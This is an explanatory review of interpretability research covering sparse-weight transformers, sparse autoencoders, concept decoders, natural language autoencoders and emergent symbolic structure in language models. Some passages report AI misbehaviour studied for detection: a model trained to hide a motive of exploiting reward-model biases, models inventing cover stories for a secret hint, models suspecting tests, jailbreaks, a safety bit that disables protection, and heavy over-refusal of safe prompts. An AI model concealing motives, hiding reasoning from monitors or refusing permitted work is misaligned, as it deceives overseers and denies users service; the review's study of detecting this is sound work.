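The bit clearly controls the model's behavior, which answers the LessWrong objection for this design. But when the model sets the bit itself, it refuses two thirds of the safe prompts, so the bit means something broader than "unsafe". Attacks meant to elicit harmful answers succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, though a model that refuses so much would resist most attacks anyway. Anyone who can set the bit to 1 can turn the protection off.

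### A world model written in symbols

*Research Agenda* (2025), by the independent AI alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis, proposes a process that would output a complete model of the world in a symbolic language. Reading the model would be like studying a vast program and a textbook of new physics. The model would have no goals of its own, and people would use it to find, for example, ways to interpret neural networks or enhance human intelligence. The agenda is theoretical and includes no experiments.

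The argument starts from the observation that people understand complicated things, such as an economy or a body, by breaking them into parts, understanding each part, and then using the parts to understand the whole, so that no step exceeds working memory. Ruthenis infers that the world has a structure that allows this. A program that found the shortest description of enough data about the world would have to discover that structure, because the shortest description states each shared fact only once. This resembles the compression measure of Elmoznino and colleagues, applied to the whole world rather than to one network's activations.

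A compressed description could still be unreadable, so Ruthenis proposes measuring its length in a language that people already know, such as Python. If an unfamiliar language described the world better, the compressor would first have to define it in Python, and the shortest definition should be a chain of simple steps that a person could follow. A neural network would be a long definition because each of its parameters would count towards the length.

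That last step is open to doubt. A network the size of Steerling-8B takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If the data run to many terabytes and the network compresses them well, 16 gigabytes could be a short description of them. The argument works only if a readable description is even shorter, which Ruthenis assumes is true of the world.

Ruthenis argues that building such models is computationally feasible because human minds do it with modest resources, and because translating between two programming languages adds only a fixed overhead. But people can't write down most of what they know about recognizing a face or catching a ball, and Ruthenis concedes that human models may be only "symbolic enough". The fixed overhead applies to the length of a description, not to the time needed to find it. As with the measure of Elmoznino and colleagues, one can only approximate the shortest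 description, and the agenda depends on a good approximation that is practical to compute.

Commenters on the post doubted that the agenda could compete with existing work. One argued that it amounts to solving program induction, the problem of finding programs that explain data, and could not see what Ruthenis would add to a field that has used neural networks and hierarchical representations for years. Ruthenis replied that large advances often come from outside a field, as cars did not come from better horse breeding, but preferred to explain the details in private. Ruthenis describes one of the agenda's three subproblems as almost untouched, namely how to divide raw data into sets that share a structure.

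Another commenter argued that a useful world model needs an agent to build it, because there are endless facts to learn about the wrinkles in shirts, and only something with goals can decide which facts are worth learning. Ruthenis would have people make that decision by choosing the data. Others pointed out that a model of the world has to model the agents in it, which might themselves be dangerous, and that a better predictor could become part of an ordinary goal-directed AI. Ruthenis would leave agents out of the data where possible, by modeling only biology or physics, and would keep the most powerful methods secret.

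The most mathematical objection uses a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which shows that computable predictors able to handle more complex sequences must themselves be more complex, so no short program can predict everything. Ruthenis accepts the theorem but answers that complex things can still be well organized. Wikipedia is far too complex to hold in one's head, yet anyone can look up a page and understand it. The theorem allows this, since it limits how short a predictor can be, not how it is organized. But Wikipedia is readable because people wrote it for other people, and Ruthenis still has to show that a compressor would divide the world into parts that people can understand.

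## Sparse weights and sparse readouts

Steerling-8B's concept module reveals little about how the transformer layers before it work. Researchers use sparsity to study such layers in two ways. They can train a model with very few connections, so that people can trace its computations directly, or they can attach a sparse bottleneck to a finished model, without changing the model, to turn its activations into a readable form.

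### A transformer with most of its weights at zero

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took the first approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In a dense transformer, a neuron can read every entry of the residual stream, so it can detect a concept even when the model spreads it over many entries. In a weight-sparse transformer, a neuron has only a few connections and can read only a few entries, which favors keeping each concept in a small number of entries.

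The models learn to predict the next token of Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It still computes gradients for all the weights, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The share of nonzero weights shrinks gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. The layers also keep only a quarter of their activations wherever they read, compute or write. This method removes connections between parts of the network, whereas Draye and colleagues removed connections between token positions.

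Gao and colleagues tested whether the result is easier to understand by writing 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and looking for the circuit the model uses for each one. A circuit is a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, one entry of a query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

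They find a circuit by pruning. Each node i has a learned number τ_i. If τ_i is positive, the node works normally; otherwise the procedure freezes it at its average activation over the training data. Training adjusts these numbers to minimize the task error plus a penalty for each node kept. The on-off choice isn't differentiable, so training uses an approximate gradient, as in the VQ-VAE. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

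### How the model closes a string

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in three steps.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later attention layer, one head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value. Its query is practically the same for every token.
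3. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type. A positive result favors a double quote and a negative one a single quote.

The table uses invented numbers for a head of width 16, so that √d_k is 4, with a constant query of 4.

| Token | Key | Scaled score | Weight | Value, double quote | Value, single quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
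| Opening quote | 5 | 5 | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| world | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | | | | 0.98 | −0.98 |

Elhage and colleagues distinguished where an attention head reads from what it moves. In this circuit, a single number per token determines each. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention entries have 41 edges in total, so even here most of their connections serve other purposes.

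A second circuit shows that such an explanation can predict mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far. A later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Because the average depends on length, two opening brackets give 0.10 among 20 tokens but only 0.025 among 80, which is less than the 0.05 that one bracket gives among 20. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even without pruning. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting stray opening brackets in a comment before the list.

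A third circuit performs a simple kind of binding. Given the line "current = set()", one head copies the variable's name to the position of "set()". When "current" appears again much later, another head finds that position by using the name as both query and key, and retrieves the variable's type. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partly understood.

### What the sparsity costs

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of the dense model when both predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues compared models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights shrank the circuits and improved predictions. Longer training also improved predictions but generally made the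 circuits bigger.

The string circuit is not typical. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they interpreted because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took a researcher about a day. Averaged over all the tasks, circuits had hundreds or thousands of edges. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes carried information in how strongly they were active as well as in whether they were active, as the bracket average does, so they are not fully discrete symbols.

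The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in sparse weights prevent this. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match frontier models, and suggest scaling them to about the level of GPT-3 to learn which circuits to look for in larger models.

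They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewards accurate translation. It also runs hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and rewards them for matching the dense model's predictions.

One experiment on a four-layer pair changed the sparse model's entry for quote type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit on a second task, about whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two hand-picked entries in a small model. They also don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit, only that the translated direction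 influences it.

### The sparse autoencoder

A bridge has the same form as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common tool for reading finished models. An SAE has no partner model. It learns to rebuild an activation a from a few entries in a long list of features. The version that Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) use for comparison in *Predictive Concept Decoders* is:

z = TopK(W_enc(a − b))

â = W_dec z

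loss = ‖a − â‖²

The encoder W_enc has one row per feature and produces a score for each, after subtracting a learned offset b. TopK keeps only the k highest scores. The decoder W_dec has one direction per feature and adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its score. An SAE usually has many more features than dimensions because the aim is to undo superposition. Other versions replace TopK with an L1 penalty. Unlike codebook features, an SAE keeps each feature's continuous strength, and the model normally runs without the SAE.

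The earlier example of three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, shows how this works and how it can fail. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the true directions, the offset is zero and k is 1.

| Activation | Scores | Kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 at strength 2 | −1, 2, −1 | Feature 2 at 2 | 0 |
| Feature 1 at strength 2, feature 2 at strength 1 | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | Feature 1 at 1.5 | 0.75 |

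In the second row, feature 2 is present, but its score is zero because the overlap with feature 1 cancels it. Someone reading the SAE would conclude feature 2 is absent.

### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

As the research group EleutherAI notes, real SAEs also cannot rebuild a model's activations perfectly, so some of what the model uses is missing from the list of features.

The loss also does not require the features to make sense. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that it would be just as low if every direction were unreadable. A person or a language model has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the text that activates it most. The usual test is whether the name predicts when the feature is active, but a name can pass this test by describing something that often occurs alongside the real cause, and then fail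 on different data.

Intervention is a better check. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the experimenters replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a network closely related to an SAE but built to approximate the model's layers. Such experiments can prove an explanation wrong, but each prompt takes a lot of human work.

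The volume of output is another problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. It describes a preliminary method that averages the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trains an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judging the two preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones, which preserve more detail.

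SAEs can also lack a feature for the concept an investigator needs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included invented research about biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An SAE trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but did not surface one for reward-model bias. AI agents that investigated the model with this SAE did no better at finding the motive than agents without it.

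### Answering questions from a list of concepts

Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce built the Predictive Concept Decoder. They trained its bottleneck to supply information that a second language model can use to predict text and answer questions, instead of training it to rebuild activations.

The encoder is much like an SAE's. It reads one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selects 16 of 32,768 concepts at each token. The decoder is a lightly retrained copy of the same model. It receives the selected concepts as vectors in place of ordinary tokens, so its attention layers can read them alongside the words of a question, but it never receives the original activations. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to select concepts that are useful for many purposes.

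The first stage of training needs no labels. Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. The original model processes the first 32, the encoder selects concepts from the activations at the last 16 of those, and the decoder predicts the final 16 tokens. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the original model assumes about a user, such as their employment.

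In a long training run, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being selected, much like codebook collapse. An extra loss that pulls unused concepts towards current activations kept over 90% in use. The concepts became easier to interpret with more training, but the improvement leveled off around 100 million tokens. SAEs with 50 active features overtook them in interpretability after about 36 million tokens.

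Huang and colleagues then tested whether the decoder could reveal information missing from the original model's answers. They compared the decoder with LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder reads the full activations, and with asking the original model directly.

- **Jailbreaks.** The prompts tricked the model into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as part of a dream, the decoder recognized the harmful action 50% of the time, and no other method reached 30%. With a more complicated disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success.
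- **Secret hints.** The model received the answer to a hard question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked about it, the model usually made up a clever method. The decoder revealed the hint far more often, but it did best without the bottleneck, and LatentQA came a close second.
- **Planted concepts.** The researchers added the vector for a concept such as "oceans" to the activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the model itself. Among the features closest to the planted vector, however, an SAE's included more directly relevant ones than the decoder's list did.

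The bottleneck therefore sometimes discards information the decoder needs. Training with it still seems to help, because a decoder trained with the bottleneck and tested without it did better than LatentQA, which has the same structure.

In return, people can check an answer against the concepts behind it. The model wrongly judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was using, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected such errors, so the decoder's explanation is probably right.

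Another example is less convincing. When the model refused harmful requests, the decoder attributed about half the refusals to concern about legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the top concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts, but the label also covered full stops, formal contexts and references to future events. A concept that broad might also be active on many harmless prompts.

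A concept can also carry more information than its label suggests. In one example, the concepts relevant to whether the model took a user to be male were labeled "Jeff" and "Luis". Each concept also keeps its continuous strength, which gives the decoder information that the labels don't contain. This is leakage, as in concept bottleneck models.

### A bottleneck made of words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in May 2026, replaces the list of features with a passage of English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

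1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with one placeholder token. The activation replaces that token's vector, so the verbalizer's attention layers read it like a word.
2. The verbalizer writes a description of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only this description and outputs an estimate of the activation.
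4. Training corrects the reconstructor directly and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good estimates.

The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (squared error of the estimate) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on summaries in which Claude guessed what a model would be thinking about at the end of a text. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial writing style, because nothing else in the objective requires readable text.

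This bottleneck is more symbolic than an SAE because words are discrete and reusable, but it isn't especially narrow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token passage could in principle carry about 8,300 bits. That is about 90 times as much as eight entries from one of Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks, and it leaves plenty of room for a private code.

The NLA's descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In the test with the hidden motive, agents could identify the motive without access to the training data when they had an NLA, but not when they had the SAE.

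Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, its NLA indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two estimates to the model's activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. In another case, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld agree that the edited state affects the model's choice, but don't think it has to be a belief about rewards. The added vector might act like a new instruction in the prompt.

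The same question arises for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. NLA descriptions mentioned this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model itself never mentioned it. Descriptions of ordinary coding sessions rarely mentioned it. The measure fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only registered how artificial a prompt looked would behave the same way.

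### Identifying a vector without describing it

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. If a verbalizer wrote "a bread recipe" for every activation about chess, and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase into a chess activation, the reconstruction would be accurate even though the description was false.

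Zhang and Turner (2026) came close to building such a system in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. They trained two NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's sincere guesses and the other from guesses Claude deliberately made false. Claude then judged whether the finished descriptions were true of the text.

| Starting guesses | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
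|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods reached almost the same reconstruction score, though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training also made the ordinary NLA's claims less accurate. It did remove useless text. When every initial guess ended with a demand to destroy Carthage, the phrase vanished within 100 training steps. The objective therefore discourages text that carries no information about the activation, but not false text that does.

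Part of the explanation may be that a few true details are enough. Even the false guesses usually included the correct last word of the text, and an NLA trained only on the part about that word reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment also used an older model and little data. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and trusting claims more when they recur across neighboring tokens.

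Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a similar mixture in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the NLAs' claims. But another language model, given only a description, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The 75% figure may overstate the problem, since a true claim about what the model plans to write next could also lack support in the text so far.

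When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. They reduced this increase by changing the reward so that the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and has to remove the noise. This can reward a description for ruling out some possible activations even when it doesn't change the best single guess. The method kept much of the gain in usefulness, but it doesn't reward truth directly.

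*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by changing each to a false alternative. For a released NLA with a high reconstruction score, only about 2% of specific claims made a noticeable difference. This figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when the content words were removed, so it seems to depend on the general subject.

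In artificial data with known facts, Dingeto found private codes in all five ordinary training runs. The reconstructor relied on particular false statements, while an independently trained reconstructor mostly did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs, where paraphrasing a description, shuffling it or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly. But paraphrasing preserves false claims, so this test could miss a code made of them.

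### What a readout leaves unchanged

SAEs, concept decoders and NLAs all train on the activations of a model whose weights stay fixed, so none of these readouts changes the model's own representations. Researchers can use them to find a direction and push the model's activations along it, but the effect lasts only for that run. If a model has one code for John as lover and an unrelated one for John as beloved, a perfect SAE will list them as two features. An NLA might write "John" for both, which would make the model look more coherent than it is.

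Dingeto reached a similar conclusion by trying to improve the descriptions. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect reconstruction raised the score it was trained on, but there was no improvement on an independent check. Changing the model did work. Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M, a small language model, with an extra loss that required simple linear readers to recover chosen content, such as which of 64 words had appeared, from its activations.

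A newly trained linear reader then scored 0.97 to 0.99 at detecting those words, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra loss. The model's predictions became very slightly worse. A new verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly 44% to 46% of the time, up from almost never. As in a concept bottleneck, someone has to choose the content beforehand. The model may also still rely on a different code, because its predictions do not have to pass through the readable one.

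## Symbol-like structure that forms without being built in

Dingeto had to add a loss during training to make chosen content readable in a model's activations. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that ordinary training already produces some of the structure that earlier designs build in, including variables, bound roles and a shared workspace. If so, an added bottleneck might be unnecessary, or might help only when data are scarce.

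### Variables in Llama

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for variables in Llama3-70B, an open language model. The prompts used the ABA and ABB patterns from Marcus's work with infants. Each prompt contained two finished examples of one pattern and an unfinished third. The tokens were random, so associations between particular words could not help. The model completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time.

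For the prompt "dog cat dog, plane car plane, cup hat", the answer is "cup". Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads work in sequence to produce it.

| Heads | Position | Result for this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads, early layers | Third word of each finished example | This word matches the first, so it is an A |
| Symbolic induction heads, middle layers | End of the prompt | The finished examples ended in A, so A comes next |
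| Retrieval heads, later layers | End of the prompt | In the unfinished example, A is "cup" |

In the first group of heads, queries and keys compare the words, while the values carry a word's position within its example and very little about the word itself. The Abstractor is designed to do the same, with fixed symbols in place of values. Ordinary induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The second group works similarly but continues a sequence of variables. The third group matches variables with variables and returns the corresponding word, as a program looks up the value of x.

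To test the first group, Yang and colleagues paired examples such as "dog cat dog" and "cat dog dog", where the third word is "dog" in both but is an A in the first and a B in the second. They copied a head's output at that word from one prompt into the other. Because the word is the same, this should change the model's answer only if the output encodes the variable, in which case the model should switch patterns and favor "hat" over "cup". A small share of the heads had this effect, in the expected layers and positions. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern the same and swapped the two words of the unfinished example.

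They also removed heads, starting with those that had the largest effects. In all three groups, the probability of the correct answer fell quickly to zero. When they instead removed the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to cause the same drop.

The variables are only approximately abstract. The outputs of the first two groups were most similar when the variable was the same, but they were also somewhat similar when the word was. Yang and colleagues think this could explain why the subject matter of a logic problem affects a model's answer, as it does a person's, even when only the form should count. Their evidence covers one model and two very simple rules, and the copying tests averaged over only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

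### Diverse data instead of a special architecture

Llama's training data are too varied to show why these variables formed. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a similar problem, with one finished example and the first two words of another. They averaged each network's activations at the third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for matched ABB prompts. Then they edited the activation on a new ABA prompt:

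h ← h − e_A + e_B

e_A and e_B are the two averages. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the answer the opposite rule requires. A high rate means the same two vectors work whatever words the prompt contains.

| What varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200: flip rate near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
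| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of words that always filled the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The networks with 100 words and two rules solved new prompts correctly without a shared variable. They developed one only after much more training, a delay like the grokking that Sheppard and colleagues studied. Whether a network had a shared variable also affected its behavior. When every word had kept one role during training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed if the roles were reversed, while those with larger vocabularies succeeded.

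Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that seem well suited to symbols. The flip rate was still 100% when one matrix produced the queries, keys and values, and about 90% when a small network replaced the dot product. An MLP without attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to solve the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not architecture, is the main cause.

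The flip rate can overstate symbol use. With two rules, the third word is an A exactly when the rule is ABA, so a network could score 100% with a single on-off code for the rule and no variable at all. A second task partly addresses this problem. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", a network must link each name to an attribute to answer "tall". A transformer and an MLP both had flip rates of 100% on this task too. But on the pattern task, the transformers formed only the first of Llama's three groups of heads. They applied the rule by gradually rotating the vector at the last position, and Li and Webb do not know how the MLP applies it.

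The amount of data also matters. The comparison of architectures used five million training prompts and 10,000 words, while the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which has a relational bottleneck, learned such patterns from 8,640 problems. The tasks differ (tokens versus images), but the gap in training data suggests that a bottleneck and diverse data can partly substitute for each other.

### An equation in place of the activations

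Marking a repeated word is a very simple kind of binding. In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks also bind the parts of lists, sentences and programs to roles. One of the authors is Smolensky, whose tensor product representations supply the equation:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

An outer product binds each filler fᵢ to its role rᵢ, and W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the sum of these products. The researchers choose the roles, then fit all the vectors, W and b to make E as close as possible to the network's activation. They then replace that activation with E and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

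In the simplest test, recurrent networks compressed a list of up to six letters into one vector and then output the letters in reverse. The equation led to the right output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks when the roles gave each letter's position from both ends. The method performed very poorly when every letter had the same role, so that E recorded the letters but not their order. MLPs and transformers gave similar results. The equation also worked in a transformer with a deliberate bottleneck, which let the output half read only a single vector.

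McCoy and colleagues then studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced its activations at every position in the problem and in all 25 layers, and accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. The best version of the equation assumed that each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task.

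Since E is a sum, one can subtract one bound pair and add another. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted "polite" as the object's adjective and added "polite" as the subject's adjective. The model should then behave as if its input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. When the researchers changed only the edited word's own vectors, replacing a word worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often, so the model seems to store structure across many positions.

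Fodor and Pylyshyn would ask whether the equation merely amounts to a long list of unrelated codes like John-agent and John-patient. The equation is flexible enough for that, so McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting it. For example, they left out every list with C in third place, then tested the equation on such lists. If three pairs were unfamiliar and no consistent rule combined letters with positions, one could only guess the letters' order, with a one in six chance of being right. The equation did far better than guessing for almost all the small networks, and also for the vectors that seven language models compute at the period after a list or sentence.

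This is strong evidence that networks can learn to reuse one code for a part in different roles. But people have to propose the roles in advance, and a scheme that makes more distinctions than the network does can fit equally well. The structure may also differ from what a linguist would expect. For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order fit the vectors at the period token much better than roles based on syntax did. The method describes the activations but doesn't explain how the layers compute them.

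### The Jacobian lens and J-space

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July, report a structure that resembles a shared workspace. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later, across many contexts. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, has two formulas:

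J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The fraction in the first formula is a Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the last layer's vector at position t′ changes when an entry of the layer-ℓ vector at position t changes slightly. E is the average over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. In the second formula, norm rescales the result, and W_U, the model's ordinary output matrix, turns it into a score for every token, which gives a ranked list of words.

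The average removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose an activation has two entries. In one prompt, raising the first entry by 1 adds 2 to the score for "spider", and raising the second by 1 adds 3. In another prompt, the effects are 2 and −3. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens uses only the first entry to score "spider".

Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. J-space therefore includes only sums of a few J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25 vectors, because about that many typically helped rebuild a middle-layer activation more than random directions did. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

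The words in J-space are often intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, it shows more abstract content that lasts over many tokens, and in the last few layers it shows the next word.

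### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues swap them. If an activation contains 3 units of the "spider" vector and 0.5 of the "ant" vector, they change it to 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and leave the rest unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8, but it answers 6 after the swap.

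They also compared J-space with the rest of the activation. For each concept, they computed the model's full vector without the lens by averaging activations from prompts about the concept and subtracting a baseline. They then split this vector into a part inside J-space and a remainder. In one test, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, they used questions like the one about the spider, in which the model has to work out an unstated concept before answering.

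| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five answers | Answer to two-step question changed |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the part inside J-space made up only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance, and the researchers made all the swaps the same size. The lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says, which makes the difference between 59% and 5% less surprising. The two-step questions are a better test because the swapped concept isn't the answer, and the gap there is smaller but still large. The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect passes through J-space in later layers.

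Another experiment tests coherence almost directly. If the model has one code for France, replacing it with the code for China should make the model answer questions about France's capital, language and continent as if they were about China. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries. They worked badly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside J-space or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. The successes are hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic reading of the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, in which every use of a concept would have its own code.

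### Which tasks depend on J-space

The model does some tasks using the same information without J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

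In a broader test, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten words the model was most likely to say next, to interfere with its reasoning rather than its choice of words.

| Little or no effect | Score well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step reasoning |
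| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Copying an answer from a passage | Recalling trivia without options |
| Judging sentiment | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarizing, translating and writing sonnets |

At the heaviest setting, two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Performance on grade-school math problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that J-space supports flexible reasoning and that more automatic processing does not need it. However, in most of the tasks where performance held up, the model had to choose or copy an answer, while in those where it failed, the model had to produce one. Removing J-lens vectors might therefore impair the model's ability to produce words, despite the precaution.

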